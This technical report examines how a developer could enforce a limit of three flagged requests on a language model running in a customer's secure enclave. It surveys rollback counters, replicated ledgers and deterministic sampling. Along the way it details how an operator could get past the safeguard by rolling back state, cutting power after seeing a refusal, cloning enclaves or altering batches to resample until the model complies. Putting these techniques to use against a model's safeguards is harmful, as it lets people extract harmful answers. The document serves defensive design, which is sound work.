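For the model, a request corresponds to the guess, and the count of flags corresponds to the tries. The counter is at 10 when the company sends its first forbidden request. The enclave saves file 11, which contains the request and a flag count of zero, then increases the counter, and only then runs the safeguard and the model. The company receives a refusal, and the flag count in memory rises to one.

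If the company now cuts the power, the enclave will accept only file 11. It processes the same forbidden request again, flags it again, and ends up with the same count of one. The company can repeat this without gaining an extra try, as long as the model gives exactly the same answer each time. After two more flagged requests the model locks, and from then on restoring any file that matches the counter ends with the model locked again.

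The saved file can be fairly small because it needs the text of the conversation, the seed and the safeguard's records, but not the cached computation. The enclave also doesn't have to save the whole conversation each time. Parno and colleagues describe an extension of Memoir in which the enclave keeps its state in memory between requests and takes a full snapshot only occasionally, for example after every hundredth request. After a crash, it reprocesses all the requests since the snapshot and checks that they produce the stored hash. This would take longer for a language model than for a password checker. If each answer takes five seconds, repeating a hundred in sequence takes more than eight minutes.

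A freshness check does not protect a lock that depends on something else the operator controls. *Rollbaccine* gives the example of a password counter that gets the time from the untrusted host. If the three-flag lock lifted after 24 hours, the company could wait for it to expire, or set the machine's clock forward, without restoring any old file.

### How fast counters are, and how soon they wear out

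All these schemes must write to lasting memory, which is slow and wears out. When Memoir appeared, the most widely available security chip was the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which the manufacturer builds into the computer. Its specification required at least four monotonic counters, but each had to sustain only one increase every five seconds. Parno and colleagues tested three chips. Two allowed only one increase every 3.55 and 4.12 seconds, respectively. The third appeared to have no limit, so its counter could reach the maximum value and stop working.

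Memoir stores its hash in the TPM's general-purpose memory instead of using the counters. The specification required TPMs to provide only 1,280 bytes of this memory, which was expected to survive about 100,000 writes. At one write a second, it would wear out in about 28 hours.

Memoir added 76 milliseconds to each request compared with a version that only encrypted and authenticated the state. Writing the request to disk took 43 milliseconds, and updating the hash took the other 33. The disk was an ordinary hard drive in a 2011-era desktop computer, so a modern solid-state drive would probably cut the writing time considerably.

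Parno and colleagues designed a second version, Memoir-Opt, to reduce wear. While the machine is on, Memoir-Opt keeps the latest part of the hash in a TPM register that does not wear out. Software can add to this register but cannot set it to a value of its choice, and a restart clears it to zero. Just before the machine shuts down, a protected routine moves the hash into lasting memory. Memoir-Opt writes to that memory only twice each time the machine is switched on and off, and Parno and colleagues estimated that the memory would last more than 136 years.

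The operator could cut the power to clear the register before the routine runs. Memoir-Opt therefore sets a warning bit, in memory that survives a power loss, whenever the register is in use. If the bit is set but the register is empty when the enclave starts, the enclave will not run. The operator might then try to rebuild an old value by adding the old requests to the register again, but Memoir-Opt prevents this by mixing a secret unknown to the operator into every addition. The drawback is that Memoir-Opt cannot recover from a sudden loss of power, so it needs a backup power supply.

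Ariadne can also reduce wear by encoding its counter so that each increment flips only one bit of non-volatile memory, the theoretical minimum. Newer TPMs can also save writes. Android's *NV Increment* code includes "orderly" counters, which force a write to non-volatile memory only when the lower digits roll over. A sudden power cut loses those digits, so the chip must skip ahead to avoid repeating a number. A scheme that requires an exact match would then lock.

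SGX processors had their own counters. Matetic and colleagues found that increasing a counter took 80 to 250 milliseconds, depending on the hardware, and that about 1.05 million writes made the counter's memory unusable. An enclave that updated its state every 250 milliseconds would wear it out in a few days. In *Trust Management as a Service*, Gregor, Ozga and colleagues (2020) give a maximum of 20 increases a second, but put the practical rate at about 13 because an update often has to wait for the previous one to finish.

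A third option is the replay-protected memory block, or RPMB, a protected part of some flash storage. *Keyless Entry* (2025) explains that the manufacturer or installer programs a secret key into the storage device once, and that every write must carry a code computed with that key. An enclave that holds the key can update the memory, but the operator can't. Each read request contains a fresh random number that the device includes in its authenticated reply, so the operator can't replay an old reply.

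Hartono and colleagues compiled figures for all three. The last column shows how long each counter would last at one increase a second.

| Counter | Time to increase | Time to read | Increases before failure | Lifetime at one a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPM | About 25 ms | About 15 ms | 300,000 to 1.4 million | 3 to 16 days |
| SGX | 80–250 ms | 60–140 ms | 1.05 million | 12 days |
| RPMB | About 20 ms | About 4 ms | About 4.3 billion | 136 years |

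Replay-protected flash is as fast as the best alternative and lasts thousands of times longer. It is easy to find because the standards for phone storage and for the NVMe drives used in servers both include it. Setting up the key is difficult, though. In *Replay Protected Memory Block (RPMB)*, the SD Association expects the feature to be used mainly in products that pair a specific card with a specific host. Hartono and colleagues assume that whoever sets up the key is trustworthy. A developer who sends a model to a customer's premises can't assume this about the customer. The developer would have to pair the storage device with the enclave before delivery, or let an attested enclave program the key into a new device and register that device with the developer.

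### Can a language model afford one update per request?

Memoir's extra 76 milliseconds is a large delay for a password checker, which answers in milliseconds, but a language model usually takes seconds. Memoir would lengthen a five-second answer by about 1.5%. A single increment of an RPMB counter would add 0.4%, and the slowest SGX counter would add 5%. Few users would notice any of these delays.

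Wear is a bigger problem. A machine that handles five-second requests back to back completes 17,280 a day. At one write per request, the TPM memory that Memoir relied on would last under six days, an SGX counter about two months, and an RPMB counter around 680 years.

A server for a large model normally handles many requests at once. At ten requests a second, an SGX counter would struggle to keep up and would wear out in about 29 hours. An RPMB counter would be busy a fifth of the time and would last almost 14 years, longer than most servers stay in use. On these figures, replay-protected flash is fast and durable enough for one update per request, unlike the older counters.

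A busy server can let several requests share one counter increase. CRISP does this for disk writes, and in one test with heavy disk use, each increase covered about 206 saves on average. Until the increase is finished, the operator can still roll back the saves waiting for it. Hartono and colleagues put this window at up to 40 milliseconds for an RPMB counter, which they simulated using the figures in the table. To close the window, CRISP offers a function that makes the program wait until the counter has caught up. If the program calls it before sending out any result, an operator who rolls back the machine can undo only work whose results nobody has seen.

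For a language model, waiting for the counter to increase just before releasing the answer may not be enough. An operator who can see how long the graphics chips are busy may recognise a short refusal before it leaves the enclave, and Hartono and colleagues note that an attacker can slow the counter down. The operator could therefore delay the increase and cut the power if the answer looks like a refusal. To prevent this, the enclave should wait for the increase before running the safeguard and the model, as in Memoir. A batch of requests can still share one increase, and the wait is short compared with the time taken to generate the answer.

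If every request increases the counter before the safeguard runs, the operator can't tell from an increase whether the request was flagged. Only flagged requests change the count of flags, so increasing the counter only for them would take just three increases over the life of the lock, and wear would not matter. But the operator carries the messages between the enclave and the counter, so it would see an increase begin as soon as the safeguard flagged something. By cutting the power at that moment, it would avoid the flag and learn that this wording gets caught. It could then keep testing new wordings without being flagged until one passed the safeguard.

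Gregor and colleagues found a way to increase the counter even less often. Their system, PALÆMON, stores secrets and freshness records for other programs. One of its first users was a company that sells software for training machine-learning models. The company wanted to limit how many models a customer could produce, and the customer could have evaded the limit by restoring an earlier state.

PALÆMON changes its hardware counter only once per run. When it starts, it checks that the number in its database equals the counter, and then increases the counter. The database is now one behind, so PALÆMON can't restart from any copy of it. While running, PALÆMON can make any number of updates at full speed, because the operator can't overwrite the memory of a running enclave with an old copy. During an orderly shutdown, it finishes its remaining work and raises the number in the database to match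 the counter.

A three-flag model could keep its count in the same way. The counter's wear would depend only on how often the operator restarted the machine, and the operator could not tell from the counter which requests had been flagged. But PALÆMON treats every crash as an attack. Gregor and colleagues accept this because they expect well-maintained machines with backup power and another copy of the service ready to take over. A customer with one server in its own building may have neither backup power nor a second copy. After a power cut, its model would stay locked until the developer accepted the customer's explanation.

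## What if the operator runs several copies?

The counters described so far belong to one machine. If the developer licenses the three-flag model for ten servers, each with its own counter, the company gets thirty tries, even if every counter works and no enclave opens an old file.

Cloning can also work on a single machine. If the counter stands at 10 and the company starts two copies of the enclave from file 10, the numbers match for both copies, so both run. *The Forking Way* (Wilde, Gruel and colleagues, 2024) explains that SGX offers no way to tell apart two enclaves that run the same program on the same processor. They have the same fingerprint and can open the same sealed files.

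An enclave that checks the counter only when it starts will miss a second copy. Memoir compares hashes before every request, so the second copy would fail as soon as the first had processed something. *Narrator* (Niu, Peng and colleagues, 2022) describes another remedy, in which the enclave changes a register in the machine's security chip when it starts, and a second copy can detect the change. Both remedies work only within one machine.

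### Moving a model can leave its counter behind

Alder, Kurnikov and colleagues (2018), in *Migrating SGX Enclaves with Persistent State*, showed what goes wrong when an operator can move a running enclave to another machine but not its counter. Against the three-flag model, their attack would work like this:

1. The company starts the model on machine A and shuts it down properly. The enclave raises A's counter to 1 and seals a file with the number 1 and no flags. The company restarts the model from this file.
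2. It moves the running model to machine B and uses it there until it locks. On B, the enclave has to use a new counter, because the old one is part of machine A.
3. On machine A, the company ends the old process and starts the model from file 1. A's counter is still at 1, so the file matches.

The company now has a locked model on B and a fresh one on A. If the enclave encrypts its files with a key that works on both machines, the company can also roll back the model on B. B's new counter starts from the beginning, so an early file from A can match it.

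An earlier migration method set a flag on the old machine to stop the enclave there from resuming. Alder and colleagues point out that a restart clears the flag if it exists only in memory, but storing it permanently means the enclave can never move back. They instead put a dedicated migration enclave on each machine so that the sealed data and the counters can move together. According to *CTR* (2022), some newer enclave designs can move a whole protected virtual machine. A counter in the old machine's flash memory would still stay behind unless the migration software transferred it.

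### Machines that keep one another's counters

In ROTE, the system that Matetic and colleagues built, a group of machines store one another's counters. Each machine runs a small rollback enclave, which serves the protected programs on that machine and remembers the counters of the other machines. When a program changes its state, an update takes four steps:

1. The program asks its local rollback enclave to raise its counter.
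2. The rollback enclave sends a signed counter value to the other machines, which record it and send it back.
3. The rollback enclave checks these replies and returns them, and the other machines confirm the value.
4. The program seals its state with the new number and continues.

After a restart, the rollback enclave requests the latest counter from the group and compares the highest value it receives with the one in its sealed file.

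Some machines may be switched off, so the enclave cannot wait for all of them. The number of replies it needs is called a quorum. A ROTE group has

n = f + 2u + 1

machines, where f is the number that the operator may have compromised and u is the number that may fail to answer. The enclave waits for n − u = f + u + 1 replies. Any two quorums then share at least 2(f + u + 1) − n = f + 1 machines. Since at most f are compromised, at least one sound machine both recorded the last update and answers after the restart. With f = 1 and u = 2, for example, the group has six machines, a quorum is four, and any two quorums share at least two.

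Decentralized Thoughts (2023), a blog on distributed systems, points out that a compromised machine can also refuse to answer. A group that must keep working under attack therefore needs u to be at least f, which means at least 3f + 1 machines.

Enclaves do not lower this number if they forget everything when they restart. Suppose there are three machines, A, B and C, and any two form a quorum. The operator holds back all messages to C and registers one model copy's request with A and B. It then restarts B, which forgets the request, and registers a second copy's different request with B and C. Both copies now have a valid quorum, although B ran only the approved program throughout.

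Decentralized Thoughts describes two measures that together bring the number down to 2f + 1. Each enclave creates a new key whenever it starts, and all parties agree on a list of current keys. After the restart, B's new key is not on the list, so its replies don't count. A replacement can join as long as at least f + 1 of the listed enclaves have kept running; otherwise, the group halts.

ROTE's updates took one to two milliseconds on a local network, but delays reached hundreds of milliseconds in groups spread over distant sites. Matetic and colleagues state that the only way to defeat ROTE is to reset every machine in the group to its initial state. However, Niu and colleagues found that an attacker could use ROTE's restart procedure to create two parallel groups, each with its own counters. In their corrected procedure, a machine readmits a restarted one only after hearing from at least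 f others in the group.

### Narrator and Nimble: the counter as a cloud service

Narrator, the system that Niu and colleagues built, runs 2f + 1 enclaves, of which f may be down at any time. Like Memoir, it stores a fingerprint of a program's state and latest request instead of a number. Each update includes the fingerprint it replaces. If two copies start from the same state, the first copy's update changes the stored fingerprint. Narrator then rejects the second copy's update because it still contains the old fingerprint.

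An operator could try to get around this by starting a second group of Narrator enclaves. To prevent that, each enclave, when first set up, registers an identifier on a blockchain, a public record that many parties maintain. A second Narrator enclave on the same machine would have the same identifier, find the existing entry and stop. But the identifier is specific to the machine, so this check alone does not seem to prevent an operator from forming another group on different machines. A developer could prevent that by releasing the model's weights only to enclaves that use one particular group.

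*Nimble*, by Angel, Basu and colleagues, describes a similar service that a cloud provider could offer its customers. The service maintains a ledger for each program, to which the program can only add entries. The entries are kept in ordinary cloud storage. Small enclaves called endorsers store only the end of each ledger, and a program accepts an answer only if a majority of the endorsers have signed it. As with replay-protected flash, each request for the latest entry includes a fresh random number, so that old answers can't be reused.

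Every new entry must state its position in the ledger. If two copies of the model have read up to entry 10, both will try to write entry 11. The endorsers accept one entry and reject the other, and the copy whose entry was rejected has to read the accepted one before trying again. Ten copies that share a ledger therefore share one count of flagged requests.

Endorsers keep their part of the record only in memory, and an endorser that restarts gets a new key. Nimble's permanent identity is a hash of the first endorsers' public keys, so the operator can't pass off a new set as the old one. Replacing endorsers takes three steps:

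1. A majority of the old endorsers sign their final state and the list of their successors, then erase their signing keys.
2. The new endorsers load the state that the operator gives them.
3. Before they start work, they check the old endorsers' signatures, check that a majority of the new ones hold the same state, and check that this state includes everything in the signed final states.

Any majority of the old endorsers includes at least one that received the latest accepted entry, so the operator cannot drop that entry during the handover. Angel and colleagues proved the safety of Nimble's core protocol with a program verifier. Nimble processes no requests during a handover, which took 0.8 seconds with 100,000 ledgers and about 7 seconds with a million.

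The table compares these services. The tests used different hardware, so small differences mean little.

| System | Time for one update | Updates per second |
|---|---|---|
| ROTE, five machines, as tested by Niu and colleagues | 4.3 ms | 231 |
| Narrator, local network | 3–8 ms | About 5,900 with five enclaves and batches of 60 |
| Nimble, data in memory | About 3 ms | About 50,000 |
| Nimble, data in Microsoft's Azure Table storage | 30–40 ms, occasionally up to 2 seconds | About 2,600 |

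All these systems require changes to the protected program. *Rollbaccine* avoids this by protecting the whole disk. It sits below the file system, intercepts every write and copies it to another machine. If a program marks a write as one that must survive a crash, it waits for the copy to finish, and it copies all other writes in the background. After a rollback, it restores the missing data from the other machine.

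In most tests, this reduced speed by 19% or less. But on a simulated mail server that constantly forces data onto the disk, throughput fell by 71% and delays grew 2.7 times. On write-heavy work, the system was 208 times faster than Nimble. Speed would matter less for a language model, which needs to save only a small state for each request. The main attraction is that the developer could run existing server software unchanged. But if ten servers each keep their own count, the company still gets thirty tries in total, even with all ten disks protected.

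### How many replicas can forget?

A replica is one of the machines that hold copies of the same record. Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman (2025), in *TEE Is Not a Healer*, worked out how many replicas a group needs when some can roll back. In their model, a replica always follows its program while running, but it may crash for good, crash and restart repeatedly, or restart from an old copy of its storage. The group stores a single value, which programs can read and overwrite.

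The number of replicas needed depends on three limits. At most k replicas are faulty, meaning that they roll back, stop for good or never stop crashing. At most r of these roll back. At most b healthy replicas crash at some point but recover with their storage intact. A group can then always return the latest value and keep working if and only if

n ≥ 2k + min(b, r) + 1

Such a group can run in two ways, and which needs fewer replicas depends on whether b or r is smaller. In the first, replicas save their state and resume from it after a restart. Each read and each write waits for n − k replies, so any read shares at least n − 2k replicas with the last write. If n − 2k is at least r + 1, at least one of the shared replicas has not rolled back. The group therefore needs n ≥ 2k + r + 1, which has the same form as ROTE's rule.

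In the other, replicas save nothing, and any replica that has restarted stops answering reads. A write still waits for n − k replies, but a read needs only k + 1, enough to include at least one replica that stored the latest write. Up to k faulty and b restarted replicas may not answer, so a read can finish only if n − k − b ≥ k + 1, or n ≥ 2k + b + 1.

| Faulty replicas (k) | Of these, may roll back (r) | Healthy replicas that restart (b) | Replicas needed |
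|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Any number | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 |

When r is no greater than b, tolerating a replica that can roll back takes as many machines as tolerating one that can give false responses, so running the replicas in enclaves doesn't reduce the number of machines needed.

These limits apply to the whole life of the system, which is a problem for a service that runs for years, since every machine will restart eventually. TEE-Rex, an algorithm by Keshavarzi and colleagues, allows any number of replicas to roll back, as long as crashes are not too frequent. It needs n ≥ d + c + 1 replicas, where d is the number that stop for good or never stop crashing, and c is the number that crash at least once. A restarted replica rebuilds its memory from the others, without a hardware counter or any saved state. If crashes are too frequent, TEE-Rex may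 stop answering, but it never returns a stale value. Recovery is hard to get right, because querying a quorum and adopting the newest answer is unsafe. Keshavarzi and colleagues found safety bugs in some earlier algorithms.

TEE-Rex would not stop cloning by itself. Its failure model covers replicas that restart and roll back, but not an operator who runs two copies of one replica at once. The stored value could also undercount flagged requests when several copies of a language model share it. Two copies could both read zero, each handle a flagged request, and each write one, so the count would miss one of the requests. A developer could give each copy its own stored value and add up the values, or use a service such as Nimble that rejects outdated updates.

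### Public ledgers do not automatically stop clones

An enclave could also record every request on a blockchain before processing it, so that all copies would have to follow the same ordered record. Niu and colleagues found this too slow and expensive for frequent updates. In 2022, confirmation took up to an hour on Bitcoin and several minutes on Ethereum, and a Bitcoin transaction cost $1.60 on average. At that price, recording one request every five seconds, or 17,280 a day, would have cost about $27,600 a day.

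Bitcoin can also reverse a recently recorded transaction, which would undo the enclave's state. Some other blockchains avoid this because a known committee signs each block, and its decisions are final as long as fewer than a third of its members are dishonest. These signatures also help prove to the enclave that a record is genuine, which it needs because it sees the blockchain only through the operator's network connection.

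Wilde and colleagues studied 29 systems that combine enclaves with blockchains, and found that protection against rollback often did not extend to cloning. Three systems in actual use were vulnerable:

- On Phala, an operator could run two copies of a program with the same code and address, and choose which one answered a request. The user could not tell which copy had replied. The attack worked even though the blockchain put transactions in order.
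- On the Secret Network, an operator could have a second copy answer questions from a different state. Measures that other researchers had proposed against rollback did not prevent this.
- Ten uses enclaves to choose who proposes the next batch of transactions. An operator could start many enclaves to raise its chance of being chosen, despite Ten's protection against rollback.

The researchers reported the flaws to the developers and suggested fixes. Some of these systems let users query a program directly, without recording the query on the blockchain. A language model would have the same weakness if anyone could query it without adding to the shared count.

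Some of the 29 systems keep no changing state, so there is nothing to roll back. Wilde and colleagues note that cloning still helps an attacker if the program's output is random, because the attacker can run many copies and keep the best result. This is the closest parallel to resampling a language model.

### Letting users detect a fork

Users can also look for clones themselves. Security researchers call it a fork when copies of one program develop different histories. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (Brandenburger, Lorenz and colleagues, 2017) presents a protocol in which each user's device keeps a small record of what it has seen. If the operator puts two users on different copies, it can never move them back to the same copy without one of them noticing that the histories conflict. Each reply also includes a number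 showing which operations a majority of users have seen, and if that number stops rising, something may be wrong.

The protocol needs no hardware counter, so the program can move between machines. A data store using the protocol ran at 72% to 98% of its speed in an ordinary enclave.

It assumes that the users are honest and trust one another, so it helps against a cloud host that serves many independent users. It does not help against an on-premises customer, who is both operator and user and has no reason to report a fork. The developer could send some requests of its own as a check, but the customer could route them to a clean copy and make its attempts on other copies, whose histories the developer would never see.

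### One count for ten servers

To hold the company to three flagged requests across all ten servers, the developer needs one ledger for the whole company. When the developer's key server releases the weights to each attested enclave, it could also send the ledger's address and the key for signing entries. A newly installed copy would then start with the company's current count instead of zero.

As on a single machine, each copy should record its request before it runs the safeguard. With Nimble, this would add 3 to 40 milliseconds to a five-second answer, or less than 1%. Capacity could be a bigger problem, because Nimble handles different ledgers in parallel but must add entries to the same ledger one at a time. At 35 milliseconds per entry, one customer's ledger could take fewer than 30 entries a second, enough for about three servers that each handle ten requests a second. Nimble's faster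 version, at about 2.5 milliseconds per entry, could support around 40 such servers. A larger customer would have to combine several requests into one entry.

A shared count also does not limit requests that are already running. Suppose the company has two flags and sends a forbidden request to all ten servers at once. Each server reads a count of two and starts work. All ten requests may finish before any new flag reaches the ledger, which gives the company 12 tries in total. In general, a limit of k flags allows up to k − 1 + m tries if m requests can run at the same time. With p = 0.001, the company's chance of a harmful answer would be at most 1.2%, compared with 0.3% for three tries. The company can do this only once, whereas it could rewind repeatedly.

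The developer could close this gap by treating every request as flagged until the safeguard clears it. But the company could then never run more than three requests at once, which would make ten servers almost pointless. Many developers would probably let the company have a few extra tries instead.

A shared count also makes the model depend on a network. If the connection fails, the model must either stop or continue without the count. If it continues, the company could remove the limit by unplugging a cable. The developer could instead divide the limit in advance, for example by allowing one flag on each of three servers and having each enforce its share with a local counter. The total limit would stay at three without any communication, but the other seven servers could not work offline.

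### If the operator runs the replicas

The simplest arrangement is for the developer to keep the count on its own server. Niu and colleagues object to central servers because they only move trust from one party to another. That objection has less force here, since the developer is the party that wants the limit enforced. The server could store only a hash of each state, so it would not need to see the company's requests, though its records would still show when and how often the company uses the model. The remaining drawback is that every customer's model would stop if the server failed.

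A customer that cannot depend on an outside connection would have to run the replicas itself. The remaining guarantees then depend on the system. ROTE is a poor choice because an operator that controls every machine can reset the whole group to its initial state.

With Nimble, the count stays fresh even if the company runs all the endorsers, as long as their enclaves are secure and the model accepts only one Nimble identity. The company can block messages or switch endorsers off, but it can't make them sign an old entry. If it restarts a majority of them, the remaining endorsers can't form a quorum, and the model stops. Angel and colleagues describe this as losing availability, not freshness.

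Someone then has to decide how to start again. Angel and colleagues suggest that customers keep occasional copies of the ends of their ledgers and, after a disaster, ask for a new Nimble instance based on one of them. Nimble protects these customers, but in the three-flag example the limit restrains the customer, so the developer would have to keep the copies and approve the restart. False reports of crashes would be a risk here too.

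Nimble's guarantee also excludes physical attacks, which Angel and colleagues say modern enclaves cannot withstand. An on-premises customer has the machines in its own building. Moving the endorsers elsewhere would protect the count, but not the enclave that runs the model. A customer that can break into that enclave and copy the weights no longer needs to reset the count.

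## Can a forced crash yield a second answer?

Memoir and Ariadne recover from crashes by letting the enclave rerun its last request. If the model draws fresh random numbers on each run, every crash gives the operator a new sample.

In the three-flag example, the company sends a forbidden request, reads the refusal and cuts the power. After the restart, the enclave runs the same request again, and the count of flags returns to one. If the model complies once in a thousand tries, a thousand power cuts give the company a 63% chance of a harmful answer. At two minutes per restart, the attack takes about 33 hours, and it uses only one flag. The counter still works correctly, because the company only loads the file that the enclave is supposed to accept.

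### Fixing the randomness in advance

Memoir prevents a forced crash from yielding a different answer by requiring the protected program to be deterministic. Its hash check allows the operator to replay only one request, and replaying that request always produces the same answer.

Parno and colleagues name three main reasons a program might behave differently on a second run: the time, random numbers, and several threads running at once. Memoir treats the time as part of the request, signed by a trusted clock if necessary, so a replay uses the original time. It computes random numbers from the generator saved in the snapshot. It does not support programs with several threads, although Parno and colleagues point to methods for making such programs deterministic. This restriction matters little for a password checker but more for a language model, which a graphics chip runs on thousands of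 threads.

In Ariadne, recovery reruns the request with the same random draw if the saved state includes the seed. In both systems, the enclave must fix the seed before it starts work. If a program draws a new random number from the processor partway through an answer, an operator could again get a different answer by forcing a crash.

Memoir also uses its saved generator to produce the random value for encrypting each snapshot. Parno and colleagues consider this safe because a replay reproduces the same snapshot, so the enclave never encrypts two different snapshots with the same value. If a language model gave a slightly different answer on replay, the enclave would reuse the value on a different snapshot, and the two encrypted files might reveal something about their contents. An enclave for a language model should therefore use fresh random values for encryption and fixed ones only for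 choosing words.

### Counting the request before the first word

Databases often handle crashes with a procedure called two-phase commit. A coordinator asks each participant to carry out an operation provisionally. Once they have all reported a result, it tells them to make the operation final. The encrypted-answer design that Parno and colleagues rejected was a version of this procedure, with the operator's software as the coordinator.

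Its weakness is that the operator can withhold the final instruction, which Parno and colleagues call "essentially equivalent to rolling it back". In general, an operator who can observe anything about the outcomes before the commit can discard any they don't like.

Language models make this easier because most chat services stream their answers, sending each word as the model produces it. A refusal usually shows in its first few words. If the enclave counts a request only when the answer is complete, the company can read "I can't help with" and cut the power, and the enclave will have no record of the attempt.

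The enclave must therefore record the request in protected memory before it releases the first word. It must also do this before it runs the safeguard, because timing can reveal the outcome too. If it also fixes the seed at that moment, one record per request is enough, because the request and seed determine the whole answer, and a company that cuts the power halfway through gets the same words again.

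This also covers a safeguard that reads the answer as the model writes it. If the safeguard stops the answer after fifty words and flags it, the company can cut the power before the enclave saves the flag. The replay will still produce the same fifty words and the same flag.

### Computing the seed from the history

Cryptographers studied a similar problem in zero-knowledge proofs, in which one party (the prover) convinces another (the verifier) of a fact without revealing anything else. Canetti, Goldreich and colleagues (2000), in *Resettable Zero-Knowledge*, asked what happens if the verifier can reset the prover and make it use the same random numbers again. In one of their examples, both sides know a large number n and a number z. The prover also knows a secret x, whose square leaves the remainder z when divided by n. Each round of the proof has three steps:

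1. The prover picks a random number r and sends the remainder of r² divided by n.
2. The verifier sends back 0 or 1, chosen at random.
3. If the verifier sent 0, the prover replies with r. If it sent 1, the prover replies with the remainder of x × r.

Either reply alone reveals nothing about x, because r is random. But a verifier that resets the prover after the first reply can send the other number and get the second reply too. For example, if n = 77, x = 10 and r = 5, the replies are 5 and 50, and dividing 50 by 5 gives the secret, 10. The attack is just as easy with the numbers used in real proofs, which have hundreds of digits.

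Canetti and colleagues constructed proofs that remain secure even if the verifier resets the prover many times or runs many copies of it. They were thinking of smart cards, which anyone could reset by disconnecting the power unless the card had its own battery or a protected memory that kept its contents.

The problem later appeared in everyday software running on virtual machines. Ristenpart and Yilek showed in *When Good Randomness Goes Bad* (2010) that random-number generators can fail when someone starts a virtual machine more than once from the same snapshot, which can make encryption and signing fail too. In a talk on this work, Ristenpart reported several such weaknesses in web browsers. *Not-So-Random Numbers in Virtualized Linux and the Whirlwind RNG* (2014) describes cases in which Linux's own generator produced the same bits each time the machine resumed from one snapshot.

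Those programs failed because they used old random numbers with new input. A language model fails in the opposite way, by using new random numbers with old input. Computing the random numbers from a secret key and everything the program has received so far fixes both problems. The same input then always gets the same numbers, and different input gets unrelated ones.

For a language model, the enclave could compute the seed from Memoir's hash of the request history, H_n, which already includes the current request:

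seed_n = F(K, H_n)

Here K is a secret key that the enclave keeps sealed, and F is a pseudorandom function. Its output looks random to anyone without the key but is always the same for the same input. The program then needs a random number for each piece of text. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, describe samplers that compute it by hashing the seed together with the position i:

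u_i = Hash(seed_n ‖ i)

One common sampler scales u_i to between 0 and 1, adds up the probabilities of the possible next pieces in a fixed order, and picks the first piece that brings the total above u_i.

There appears to be no published language-model system that computes its seeds in this way. The design is an inference from Memoir and the research on resets. It would have these effects on the company in the example:

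- After a crash, the company can replay only the same request with the same history, so it gets the same seed.
- If the company sends the same request again as a new request, the history is longer and the seed is different. This is an ordinary retry, and the safeguard counts it.
- If the company starts ten copies from one state and sends them all the same request, it gets ten identical answers. It could still send each copy a different harmless request first, which would give each one a different seed, so a shared ledger is still necessary.

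The key, K, has to stay secret from the company. Suppose the model complies only when the first random number is above 0.999. If the company knew K, it could compute the seeds for thousands of possible histories without running the model, and find a harmless earlier request that leads to such a number. It would then need only one counted try. The key also has to stay the same after reinstallation, since a new key gives a new draw. The developer's key server could send each customer's enclaves the same key every time it releases the weights.

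### Why the same seed can give a different answer

All this assumes that the model's calculations are repeatable, but on an ordinary server they are not. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In arithmetic that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

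A language model adds up long lists of numbers at every step. The graphics chip splits each list into parts and adds each part separately, and the split can depend on how many requests the chip is processing together. Servers batch requests for speed, and the batch changes as requests arrive and finish, so the same request can produce slightly different probabilities on different runs. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which researchers sent one prompt 1,000 times to Qwen-3-235B, a large open model. They got 80 different answers, even though the model always chose the most probable next piece of text instead of sampling at random.

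An operator can influence the batch. It could send its forbidden request alongside three harmless ones, cut the power, and arrange for the replay to run alongside seven. Memoir's hash records which requests arrived and in what order, but not which ones the chip processed together, so the batch is in effect an input that the hash does not cover.

The company's gain from a forced crash depends on how often rounding changes an important choice. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, first one at a time and then in changing batches, with 512 tokens per answer. In most cases, the two answers were identical for the first few hundred tokens. After the first difference, they usually diverged completely.

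These results suggest that rounding is a poor substitute for resampling, since a refusal normally begins in the first few words. Suppose the first word decides whether the model complies, and rounding can shift the probability of complying from 0.00100 to 0.00101. With the seed fixed, the replay can differ only if the random number falls within that gap, which happens for about one request in 100,000. If it falls outside, further crashes don't help. However, a long answer contains more near-ties, and an operator can look for requests where the model is almost equally likely to comply or refuse. Larsen's tests at temperature 0 suggest that such requests exist, although inconsistent judging explains part of the variation in those tests.

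### Making the calculations repeatable

The direct solution is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. This is called batch-invariant computation, and it can be slow. On an NVIDIA H100 chip, Gond and colleagues measured 527 trillion operations per second for standard matrix multiplication and 194 trillion for a batch-invariant version. When they switched on the deterministic mode of SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, its throughput fell by between 24% and 36% on larger workloads.

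LLM-42 instead lets the server work quickly and checks the result before anyone sees it:

1. The server generates a few dozen pieces of text at full speed, in whatever batch is convenient.
2. It runs the model over those pieces again in a single pass. This pass always has the same size, so the chip always adds the numbers in the same order.
3. It keeps the pieces that match, up to the first difference. There it uses the piece from the checking pass and discards the rest.
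4. It replaces the cached computation with the version from the checking pass, so that small errors can't affect later text.
5. It releases the checked text and continues from there.

Checking is fast because the model can process many known pieces of text at once, but has to generate new ones one at a time. The table shows the output, in pieces of text per second, of a server handling eleven requests.

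| Requests that need a repeatable answer | Method | Output per second |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary | 931 |
| One of eleven | SGLang's deterministic mode | 415 |
| One of eleven | LLM-42 | 911 |

SGLang's mode slows down all eleven requests even though only one needs a repeatable answer, while LLM-42 does extra work only for that one. But an attempt limit would need repeatable answers to every request, because the company could otherwise resample any request exempt from the check. Gond and colleagues also tested LLM-42 with every request requiring a repeatable answer. It recomputed at most 11% of the text and was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on every workload except one, where it was 6% slower.

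LLM-42 lets users request a repeatable answer through a setting that is off by default. A developer enforcing an attempt limit would have to turn this setting on permanently. The developer would also have to keep the discarded text inside the enclave, because that text is a second sample from the model.

Ribeiro Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026), in *EigenAI*, wrote their own calculation routines with a fixed order of addition. They report that these run at 95% to 98% of the speed of NVIDIA's standard matrix library on H100-class chips. This slowdown is much smaller than the one Gond and colleagues measured, but the two groups tested different routines, and neither figure is for a whole server under load.

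To test repeatability, Ribeiro Alves and colleagues ran 1,000 summarising, reasoning and coding prompts on two separate H100 machines. After each run, they hashed the prompt, the model's numerical scores and the text. Every hash matched across 10,000 runs. If the runs are a fair sample, the true mismatch rate under those conditions is probably below 0.03%. The test did not include an operator trying to cause a mismatch.

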